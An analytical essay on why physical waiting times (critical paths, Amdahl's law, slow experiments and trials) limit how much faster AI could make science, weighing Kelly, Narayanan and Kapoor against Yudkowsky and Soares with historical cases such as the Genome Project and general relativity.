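# Physical waiting time as a limit on what money and computing power can buy

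## Why some durations cannot be bought

Some work takes a minimum amount of calendar time no matter how much anyone spends on it. Concrete has to harden before it can support a wall, and cells have to divide before a biologist can count them. More money, labour and computing power can shorten a project that contains such steps, but the project will still take at least as long as those steps do. Project managers have planned around this limit since the 1950s and computer engineers since the 1960s, and both groups have developed useful terms and simple arithmetic for it.

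The same arithmetic applies to artificial intelligence. If an AI system did all the thinking in a research project a thousand times faster than people do, the project would not finish a thousand times sooner, because part of the time is spent waiting for physical processes. Researchers disagree about how large that part is and how much of it a very capable AI could avoid. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the time a process physically needs with the time it takes today.

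### Serial steps and the critical path

Two steps are serial when one cannot begin until the other has finished, and parallel when they can go on at the same time. *Serial time* is the calendar time that serial steps take because they must follow one another, whatever the resources. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's book on why software projects run late, gives an example of each kind of work. Reaping wheat can be divided among workers, so twice as many reapers finish in half the time. Bearing a child takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned." Most projects combine serial and parallel steps. According to Brooks, the number of months a project takes depends on its sequential constraints, while the largest useful number of workers depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A manager can therefore plan to use fewer people over more months, but cannot count on more people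 finishing in fewer months.

Engineers also distinguish *latency*, how long one item takes from start to finish, from *throughput*, how many items finish per unit of time. If one incubator grows a cell culture in ten days, a hundred incubators produce ten cultures a day on average, but each culture still takes ten days. Money increases throughput much more readily than it reduces latency, and in some cases it cannot reduce latency at all. For example, a signal cannot reach a computer 300 metres away in less than a microsecond, because light takes that long. A laboratory that screens ten times as many compounds a month is ten times faster in one sense, but the result for a particular compound comes no sooner unless that compound had been waiting in a queue.

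A project's *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. Its total duration is the shortest time in which the project can finish. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes how to compute the critical path for large engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. A delay in a step on this path delays the project by the same amount. Other steps have slack, or "float", and hurrying them does not shorten the project.

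The first full test of critical-path scheduling was the construction of a $10 million DuPont chemical plant. The plan contained 393 jobs and 156 constraints from design work and deliveries. Only about 10 per cent of the jobs were critical, along with seven deliveries, three of which the company's ordinary schedulers had overlooked. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and speeding up the few critical jobs would have saved another two months while adding 1 per cent to direct costs. These results were only on paper, because DuPont did not follow the computed schedule, but they show that total effort can be a poor predictor of total duration.

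Kelley and Walker also gave every job a "crash duration", a limit to how fast anyone can do it. This report uses *floor* in a similar sense, to mean the shortest duration a process can reach with a given method, however much anyone spends on it. In the DuPont test, however, the planners calculated crash durations by adding as many workers as was reasonable within a 40-hour week, because the company had authorised nothing longer. Night shifts might well have shortened them further. Minimum durations in planning documents often depend on conditions that nobody has tried to change.

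### How time differs from other inputs

Producers can usually substitute one input for another, such as aluminium for copper or machines for clerks, and they can also save inputs for later. Neither is straightforward with time. The management writer Peter Drucker, quoted in CODE Magazine's *Managed Coder On Time*, calls time "totally perishable". If a laboratory stands idle in March, it cannot use those hours in April. A company can borrow against next year's revenue and spend the money today, but it cannot borrow time from next year.

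The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen distinguished between stocks and funds, as Vienneau (2009) summarises. A *stock* is something a producer can draw on at any rate, so a heap of coal can last a winter or burn in an afternoon. A *fund*, such as a machine, gives its services only up to some maximum rate, so owning one oven for a thousand hours is different from having a thousand oven-hours on Monday morning. A baker who buys enough ovens can have the thousand oven-hours on Monday and bake a great many loaves, but each loaf will take as long to bake as before. Georgescu-Roegen wanted economists to describe production by the timing of each factor's use, whereas the standard formulas relate only the amounts of inputs to the amount of output.

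Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with the production of ordinary goods. If labour, capital and land double, the output of ordinary goods in a given time at least doubles, because producers can do the same thing twice. Research has no such guarantee, because two teams can write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Doubling the resources reliably allows two projects to be done in the same time, but it halves the time for one project only if the work can be divided that way.

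Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory or lower its cost. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several cycles. Trammell does not consider this a permanent physical limit. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the whole factory quickly. He claims only that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use productively today.

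### Four sources of duration

A step can take a long time for four quite different reasons, and a single step in a laboratory may involve all of them.

One reason money cannot shorten some durations is that they depend on the rate of a physical process. Blekhman's essay on biomedical research, *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives examples. Researchers have to culture cell lines, breed mice to the right genotype over many months, and, for some diseases, wait until the animals have aged before they get a first meaningful reading.

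Another source of delay is the need to learn from one result before choosing the next test. If a chemist must see how one batch of molecules behaves to know which molecules to make next, the batches must run one after another, even if each takes an hour and the laboratory has a thousand free benches. A *round* is one such batch of experiments, run side by side, whose results the team needs before it can choose the next batch. The wait comes partly from ignorance, since a chemist who could predict the result of a batch would not have to wait for it. This is why this source of delay matters so much in arguments about very capable AI.

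Queues for scarce capacity add more time. Blekhman mentions waiting lists at shared facilities and *lead times* for reagents and specialised instruments, meaning the time from ordering something to having it in use. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a typical recipe at the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, calls for three hours in a furnace. In the same article, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the lab's scientists, describes researchers who have an idea and then wait three months; furnace time can account for very little of that wait.

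Projects also have to wait for people's permission. Grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, according to Blekhman, and ethics approvals, animal-welfare approvals and data agreements between universities can take many more months. Kelley and Walker already treated the authorisation of funds as an ordinary job in the project diagram, so waiting for approval can be on the critical path.

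Physical rates and the need to learn are part of the process itself. Queues, permission, idle hours and poor coordination make up *removable delay*, which is removable only in the sense that nature does not require it. Removing it may be politically hopeless, or unwise where an approval protects patients.

A company that Blekhman describes gives some idea of how much of the usual time can be removed. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and not from the AI, which seems right. The case is also evidence against treating today's long timelines as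 biologically necessary, since the animals presumably responded no faster than those in other laboratories. However, the 24-hour figure comes from the company's own announcement, and a measurement made within a day cannot detect effects that take longer to appear.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the subject differently, sorting the obstacles into experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. This works well for showing where scientists get stuck, but the verification category combines two things that should be separated when asking what money can buy. Showing that an aircraft part is safe requires tests, which have a duration of their own, while the wait for the certificate afterwards depends on how quickly an office issues it.

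### Amdahl's law

When only part of a project gets faster, the gain for the whole follows from a formula that engineers call Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose part of a process takes a share f of the total time, and that part becomes k times faster. It then takes f/k of the original total, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speedup of the whole process, S, therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large k becomes.

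Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a shopping trip to make the point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. With a car ten times as fast as the horse, f is 2/3 and k is 10, so S is 2.5 and the trip takes 72 minutes. With an infinitely fast car it would still take the hour in the shop. (Yudkowsky and Soares think the analogy makes the limit look tighter than it would be for an AI.)

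The law comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors working together. Amdahl (1967) contains his reasoning but no equation. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were for what he called data management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose design might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it to 20 per cent would limit the speedup to 1/0.2, or five times, and cutting it to a third would limit the speedup to 7.5 times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

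Blekhman applies the formula to science. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project's timeline, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 5 per cent, which is an assumption. If the share were 50 per cent, the same speed-up would nearly halve the project's length.

The slow steps' share of the total time also grows as the other steps speed up. Anthropic describes this happening in its own work in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it,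 review will become the bottleneck. Anthropic says the bottleneck in computer security has already moved from finding flaws to patching them, after one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks.

Economists have a looser version of the same idea. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) writes that the effect of AI on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Share and productivity correspond closely to f and k. Amdahl's formula has no separate term for the strength of bottlenecks. It adds durations, which assumes that more of a fast step can never make up for a slow one. That assumption is sometimes false in research, where better thinking can make an experiment unnecessary.

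The best-known reply to Amdahl came from John Gustafson at Sandia National Laboratories. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that the formula holds the size of the task fixed, which hardly anyone does outside academic exercises. People who get a bigger computer run a bigger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run for about as long as before. His group had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physical simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Put those shares into Amdahl's formula and the speedup is somewhere between 110 and 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, by comparing the machine with a single processor working through the same enlarged problem. Gustafson's formula is

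scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

where N is the number of processors and s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's arguments are compatible. Gustafson's users waited as long as before but got far more done in that time. Similarly, a laboratory with a bigger budget can test 500 molecules instead of 50 in a 90-day animal study. The larger study increases throughput but still takes 90 days. It saves calendar time only if it makes a later study unnecessary.

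### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team is developing a drug in rounds. Each round takes 160 days, with 40 days of design, 10 days of making samples, 20 days of cell tests and 90 days of animal tests, one after the other and with no delays for queues or permits. The team needs four rounds, and each design depends on the animal results from the round before, so the project takes 640 days.

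If an AI does the design work 1,000 times faster, forty days become about an hour. With f = 0.25, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup S of 1.33, so the project takes about 480 days. A much weaker system that made design only ten times faster would already bring the project down to 496 days, and any further speedup in design could save at most another 16.

Changing the plan saves more time. Suppose the AI chooses samples well enough, or tests enough variants in parallel, that the team learns in two rounds what used to take four. The project then takes about 240 days. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this reduction because it assumes a fixed list of steps, and the new plan removes half of them.

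The team could also use a *stand-in test*, a faster measurement that it trusts to predict the result of a slow one. If it relies on the cell tests and skips the animal tests in the first of the two remaining rounds, that round takes 30 days. The second takes 120, so the total is about 150 days.

| Plan | Rounds | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 640 | 1 |
| Design 1,000 times faster | 4 | about 480 | 1.3 |
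| Four rounds merged into two | 2 | about 240 | 2.7 |
| No animal test in the first of the two rounds | 2 | about 150 | 4.3 |
| One full round | 1 | about 120 | 5.3 |

Skipping the animal tests risks a delay. If the cell results turn out to be misleading and the team has to add another full round, the project takes 270 days, compared with 240 if it had used animal tests in both rounds. On these numbers, skipping them still saves time on average as long as the extra round is needed less than three times in four.

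One full round of about 120 days is left, which is the minimum for this method. Even a team whose first design was perfect would have to make the samples and run both tests to find that out, and a larger budget would not shorten the wait. A different method, starting the cell tests and the animal tests together, would cut the round to 100 days, but the team would then give animals some compounds that the cell tests would have ruled out.

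## The case that the physical world sets the pace

Some writers expect minimum durations like these to determine how fast a very capable AI could change the world. They accept that such an AI might think much faster and better than people do. But they think science and industry also need other things, and they expect these, especially experiments, to keep taking months or years.

### Kelly on intelligence and work

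Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made an early statement of this view in *Thinkism*, which he posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", a sudden burst of progress once machines could improve their own intelligence. In one scenario he quotes, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced machines.

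Kelly calls the belief behind such stories "thinkism", the idea that enough clever thinking will solve a problem. He says it confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could find out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data, and experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, which means years, months, or at least days. Physicists also have to build instruments, and even if they were a thousand times smarter than today's, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects people to simulate cells very fast one day, but they will still have to check each simulation against real cells, which go at their own speed.

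Kelly thinks a smarter-than-human machine could well appear before 2045, and he hopes it will speed up discovery significantly. But he denies that discoveries will come "the minute, hour, day or year" it appears. Yet he opens the essay by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, which is a much bigger claim, because something that takes more than a year could still happen within a lifetime.

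### Learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through the same kind of loop, in which a better system could handle more realistic conditions and so collect better data for further improvement. This took AlphaZero a few hours and self-driving cars more than two decades. Nobody could safely put a barely tested driving system into a million cars to get the data sooner, which limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

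The total wait depends heavily on that cap. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company wants to go from 10 cars to 10,000, and each round of testing lasts six months. If it can safely double the fleet after each round, it needs ten rounds, or five years. If it can safely multiply the fleet by ten each time, it needs three rounds, or 18 months.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same restriction applies to new knowledge about people, from drug testing to economic policy. They see "hard limits" here because societies probably will not, and in their view should not, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people. Organisations also keep much of what they know unwritten, so some of the learning has to happen separately in each industry or even each firm. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating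 station, until factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, however fast AI methods improve.

The next year, in a machine-learning conference keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applied this to AI that builds its own successors. He argued that this ability alone would not let an AI cure diseases, because the hard part of developing treatments is clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He added that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, perhaps from AI improving itself, makes future effects look very different from past ones.

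### Data that has to grow

For an article on whether AI will cure cancer, the online publication Transformer interviewed several biologists who work with AI. Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, expects AI to get stuck on questions that need data nobody can produce at scale. Jacob Kimmel, co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, gives the lifespan of a primate as an example.

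A biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, and measuring what is in a cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve. They can watch tissue in a dish, but it is a poor copy of a tumour in a living body. Researchers must also wait five years to find out whether patients in a cancer trial stay in remission that long. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out that improving the odds that a drug works does not make it faster to prove that it works.

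Stand-in tests, such as measuring the level of a substance in the blood, could replace these long follow-ups. But researchers would need data from human trials to know which tests to trust, and for now those trials take as long as usual.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Major advances need information that nobody has collected yet.
2. Only physical tests can supply it.
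3. Some of those tests have a floor that no budget can lower.
4. Many of them have to run one after another.
5. These slow chains of tests set the pace of progress as a whole.

Kelly needs only one unavoidable test with a minimum duration to rule out instant results. A forecast that results will take decades requires long chains of such tests, and most other progress must also have to wait for them.

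### How much new information a discovery needs

Kelly is right that some questions need new data. If the existing evidence fits two theories equally well, thinking harder will not show which is true. It is less clear how often a lack of data holds science up.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, collects cases in which people had what they needed for an advance but failed to make it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. The reply also cites an experiment in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It suggests that a better mind might make scientific breakthroughs from surprisingly little data.

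I don't think the Napoleon case can carry that much weight.

 Respondents had seen his portrait many times before, so the 42 pixels only had to pick him out from faces they already knew.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked in a similar way. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body, a task on which structural biologists had spent about 50 years. Work that could take a doctoral student years in the laboratory became a computation. But AlphaFold had learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge and tidy collection of measured structures, and Transformer notes that cancer researchers have nothing like it. So intelligence can sometimes replace new measurements if enough old ones exist. Kelly does not estimate how many fields have enough.

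Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have inherent limits on prediction, which might make some waiting permanent. For instance, no AI could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless. Drug trials are a doubtful example, though. They measure a treatment's average effect across many patients, which can be predictable even when individual cases are not.

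### Which of the waits are physical

Several of these examples show that something is slow today, but not that it has to be. The figure of 10 to 15 years for clinical trials includes recruitment, approvals and gaps between phases as well as the time patients take to respond. Factory owners took 40 years to work out what to do with electric motors and reorganise their plants, but rebuilding a factory does not take that long. Transformer also reports Kimmel's view that robots still struggle with delicate laboratory work. That is a limitation of current engineering, which a very capable AI might improve.

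Incentives are even less of a physical limit. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky lists incentives, biological complexity and poor data as tighter limits than intelligence. She may well be right, but people can change incentives without having to make cells divide faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that if a society refuses to let companies scale up risky experiments, the delay is as real as one from biology, and a forecaster should count both. But these are different kinds of limit, because a frightened government could relax its testing rules within weeks, while it could do nothing about the lifespan of a primate. Limits that depend on caution are also little help in predicting what an AI, or a state, could do if it ignored the caution.

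*Think Twice* uses the Second World War to show how much slack normal schedules contain. It credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and estimates that innovation ran at three to four times the pre-war rate, though it acknowledges that the figure is subjective. The list is generous, since working radar and the first jet aircraft both came before the war. Even if the estimate is right, innovation at three to four times the normal rate still takes substantial time.

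Checking a model of a cell against real cells takes as long as the cells take, but Kelly treats this one-time delay as if it happened with every simulation. Once the model has passed, researchers can use it for thousands of similar questions without repeating the whole check. Engineers already design large bridges mainly by calculation. A commenter on Kelly's repost of the essay adds that when a model includes enough of the world, experimenting on it is thinking, but grants that no model covers everything.

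### How many tests must run in turn

*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. One of its examples, a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time with 23 nanolitres of each, raises throughput but doesn't shorten the time each test takes.

Making an experiment smaller can shorten it. The reply suggests that a physicist could drop a grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Without air, an object takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall a height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 3.4 seconds from the top of a 56-metre tower and 14 thousandths of a second from a height of one millimetre. The small experiment can stand in for the large one because both follow the same law, but a biologist who replaces a patient with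 a mouse, or a mouse with a dish of cells, can't be sure the results will carry over.

Choosing better experiments could save more time. *Think Twice* describes a hypothetical intelligence that could learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, but it gives no evidence for that ratio. The time saved also depends on how the thousand would have run. If each had to wait for the one before, the total wait falls to a hundredth, but if they would all have run at the same time, replacing them with ten saves money but no time.

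Even if each trial takes as long as ever, as Teslo says, AI could shorten the wait for a working drug by improving the choice of candidates. Suppose a trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works. A company that tests candidates one after another will need ten trials on average, or 50 years, to find a drug that works. If AI raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to two trials, or ten years, an 80 per cent reduction. Without AI, a company that could afford to test ten candidates at once would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding a working drug within five years.

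### From one project to progress as a whole

Immortality and primate lifespan are among the slowest things anyone could study, and the limits on studying them do not apply to mathematics, software or even most of medicine. A fixed delay also postpones an increase in research output without making it smaller. If researchers start 100 ten-year projects a year and AI lets them start 1,000, they will still finish 100 a year for the next decade, and 1,000 a year after that.

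Starting more projects does not help when each one needs the result of the one before, because the delay recurs at every step. Kelly assumes a chain of this kind when he says that immortality will take many generations of experiments on living organisms. He may be right about ageing, but he does not show that most important technologies depend on such chains.

This objection applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the loop of use and improvement they describe runs through almost every industry. But most of the delays in that loop come from caution, habit, regulation and unwritten knowledge. So the evidence that the whole economy moves slowly is mainly about delays that could be removed, while the evidence for waiting times that can't be shortened comes from a narrower set of fields.

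### What survives the reply

*Think Twice* says that the calendar of a superintelligence might run in microseconds instead of months. But faster thinking would not make an experiment run faster. To a mind ten million times faster than a human one, a reaction that takes an hour would seem to last more than 1,100 years. *Think Twice* concedes that physical experiments will still have to verify the models.

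Better theories and better-chosen experiments can take tests off the critical path, and a new method can reduce the minimum time needed for a test that stays on it. But no matter how fast the thinking between tests is, the result still cannot arrive before the last indispensable test ends.

The tests someone needs depend partly on how sure they have to be. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for millions of people will want the full trial. Someone willing to accept being wrong one time in ten can stop testing earlier.

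## The case that intelligence gets round most of the waiting

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect much shorter waits for experiments than today's. Minds that fast would soon notice that experiments were their main bottleneck, and would have plenty of time to work out how to get by with fewer.

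### Six ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to do this:

1. Reread old data. Earlier observations sometimes contain the answer already. By the 1850s astronomers knew of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, so anyone with a new theory of gravity could check it against their records without going near a telescope.
2. Find a faster test. A paint maker who wants to know whether a coating will survive twenty summers can put it under strong ultraviolet lamps for a few weeks, provided the lamps damage it in the same way as the sun.
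3. Run many weak tests at once. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, gives an example from astronomy. Turbulent air can shift a star's image about as much as the Sun's gravity does, but at random, so astronomers average over many images. This only works if the errors are independent. At one site in 1919 a telescope apparently changed its focal length just before the eclipse became total, which affected all nineteen of its photographs.
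4. Combine tests and untangle the results. A farmer can compare two seeds, two fertilisers and two watering schedules by planting all eight combinations in one season instead of taking three seasons, and then work out each effect from the averages.
5. Build faster apparatus. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that orders a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one.
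6. Build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. A traveller who doesn't know whether the sockets abroad supply 110 or 230 volts can pack a charger that accepts both.

Engineers already think more and test less when tests are expensive. Programmers can change software cheaply, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. Designers of space probes spend a long time getting the probe right before launch, and give it general-purpose instruments so that people on Earth can later run unplanned experiments. A mind that could think at almost no cost might treat most experiments this way. However, careful design works for probes partly because engineers know the laws of motion very well, and nobody knows the biology of a tumour that well.

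### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky (2013) had already discussed the problem, more hesitantly, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He defines time as an economic resource, the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggests calling it "serial causal depth". Brains have little of it because a neuron fires only about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in a second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row. A single processor could run about 10^14 steps in a row in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, they would have said only about 10^12 sentences, though a sentence is a much bigger step than a multiplication.

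Yudkowsky infers that most research fields are limited by brainpower rather than equipment, because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. He recognizes exceptions. Like Kelly, he notes that particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, which run on full schedules, and he adds that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time.

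That inference is weaker than it looks, because cell cultures keep growing and furnaces keep heating after everyone has gone home. Working round the clock would speed things up only by what Yudkowsky himself, elsewhere in the paper, calls a small integer factor.

He also points out that nobody has had much reason to build instruments faster than slow human researchers can use. If instruments became the bottleneck, investment would move to them. But new instruments take time to build, and he compares this delay to the late neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in that reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission fragments. Without them the factor would have been only 0.9946, and the reaction would have died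 out. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If the comparison holds, even a small need for new equipment could limit how fast an AI grows, unless the AI could keep improving with the equipment that already exists.

Yudkowsky's suggested way around the waiting was much like the scenario Kelly had quoted, in which an AI solves protein folding and builds advanced machines from proteins it has ordered. He noted that some commercial laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. AlphaFold has since done much of the protein-structure prediction, but that has not been enough to produce such machines. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had a far more general AI in mind.

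Yudkowsky also observes that science speeds up very little when more scientists join it. He favours the explanation that bureaucracy and the difficulty of sharing knowledge slow them down, which would mostly not limit a million copies of an AI, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field. The alternative is that discoveries have to build on earlier discoveries, which would limit the copies too. Overall, he expects a fast AI to spend some time waiting for the physical world, but thinks the total may not look very large from outside.

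Loosemore and Goertzel are more confident in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They ask whether slow experiments, such as those needed to develop faster chips, would stop a human-level AI from becoming 100 to 1,000 times more capable. They suggest that an experiment may look slow only because nobody has thought of a quick version. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn the same thing from clever "micro-experiments", though the paper doesn't describe any.

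Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that more scientists would find faster ways to do experiments. Research laboratories are short of good scientists, and it would be an unlikely coincidence if they had also reached the physical limit on how fast anyone can do experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel write that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow.

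The argument makes it likely that there is room for improvement, but it does not establish how much. If better scientists could make experiments only five times faster, today's laboratories would be well short of the limit, but a thousandfold speedup would still be out of reach. People who run five-year cancer trials also have good reason to blame nature for the delay. Loosemore and Goertzel's most striking forecast, a thousand years of science and technology in one year, assumes that the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor.

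### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, as an example of intelligent people speeding up a project by working on its bottlenecks. They say that it finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan and $300 million under budget, and that most of the genome was mapped in the last two years with better methods and equipment.

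The first part is about right. According to the US genome institute's announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (NHGRI, 2003), Congress had expected the work to take until the end of 2005. The consortium finished in April 2003, two and a half years early, which saved a useful but not dramatic one sixth of the planned time. But many scientists had doubted that the project could keep even to the original schedule, so the saving may understate what better methods achieved.

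The claim about the last two years is less accurate. By about 1999 the project had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome, according to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*. In June 2000 it announced a draft that covered 90 per cent of the gene-containing part, although only 28 per cent of this had reached its final standard of accuracy, according to NHGRI. So researchers did most of the sequencing between about 1999 and June 2000, then spent almost three years correcting errors and closing gaps. Mapping in the strict sense came earlier. An international group published a genetic map with almost 6,000 markers in 1994.

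The burst is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares than the early finish, because going from less than 15 per cent to a draft of nearly everything in a year or so is a very large acceleration. But money played a part as well as ingenuity, since competition from a private company, Celera, had pushed the public project to add resources. The burst also came after long preparation. The first automated sequencing machine went on sale in 1987, and engineers improved such machines for years afterwards. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project, funding for pilot sequencing of human DNA was due to begin only in April 1996.

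Sequencing also divides well into separate tasks. Each read covered fewer than about 1,000 letters, so the genome needed at least three million reads, and hardly any of them had to wait for the result of another. The project shows how far people can raise throughput when a big job consists of short, independent ones, but it offers little evidence about a single test that takes five years. Even in sequencing, better organisation was not enough. Almost 400 gaps remained in 2003, and closing them required new technology.

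### Eight years for general relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a case where thinking made waiting unnecessary. They write that eight years passed before anyone tested it on new data, and that the delay blocked no real progress because the theory was already clearly correct.

Einstein realised in 1907 that gravity should bend light, and in 1911 he published a figure of about 0.87 arcseconds for starlight that just grazes the Sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He did not yet have general relativity, which he completed in November 1915 and which doubled the figure to about 1.75. British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, eight years after he published the first figure but only three and a half years after he completed the theory.

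The earlier date does help the argument in another way. Astronomers went to the Crimea in 1914 to measure the bending, but war and bad weather stopped them. Good photographs should have shown about twice the bending that Einstein was then predicting, but he corrected the figure without their data.

The war accounts for some of the three and a half years. According to *Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980), only one copy of Einstein's paper on his field equations reached England during the war. But part of the wait was physical, because the astronomers needed a total eclipse, preferably with bright stars close to the Sun, and money could not make one happen sooner.

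General relativity had evidence in its favour before the eclipse, because it accounted for the drift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Yudkowsky and Soares say human scientists gave Einstein little credit for this because the data were older than the theory. They regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people who fool themselves or cheat. Philosophers still argue about whether successful predictions support a theory more strongly than facts it was built to fit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains. British physicists took notice of the Mercury result but were not inclined to accept the theory before the eclipse.

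The eclipse data were not obviously better than the older evidence from Mercury. The two British teams reported 1.60 ± 0.31 and 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that the results agreed precisely with the theory. A few months earlier, the leader of an American expedition to the 1918 eclipse had reported that its measurements ruled out Einstein's value. The evidence from Mercury was a better guide than that report.

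Old data could not decide between general relativity and a later rival. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory that, according to Will, gave the correct orbits and bending of light but no gravitational redshift, the stretching of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field. Nobody measured the redshift conclusively until 1960, though a good thinker might have preferred Einstein's theory for other reasons. Will also thinks that the lack of firm experimental support was partly responsible for declining interest in general relativity from the 1920s until the 1960s, so slow testing may have held back science.

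Yudkowsky and Soares add that there were quicker tests of general relativity, and that a civilisation with spaceflight could have compared clocks on satellites in less than a day. They are probably right about the time needed, because relativity makes a clock in a GPS orbit gain about 39 microseconds a day, which is easy to measure with an atomic clock. But the test is this fast only for a civilisation that already has the rockets and the clocks, and people first put a caesium atomic clock into orbit in June 1977, more than 60 years after Einstein finished the theory.

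The satellite that carried that clock, NTS-2, is probably also the source of their example of building for both hypotheses. They say that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. According to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, NTS-2 had a single clock system with a correction that engineers could switch on. The engineers ran the clock in orbit for about 20 days, found that it gained 442.5 parts in a trillion where relativity predicted 446.5, and then switched the correction on. So they still did the test, but launching before they had the answer saved them a separate mission.

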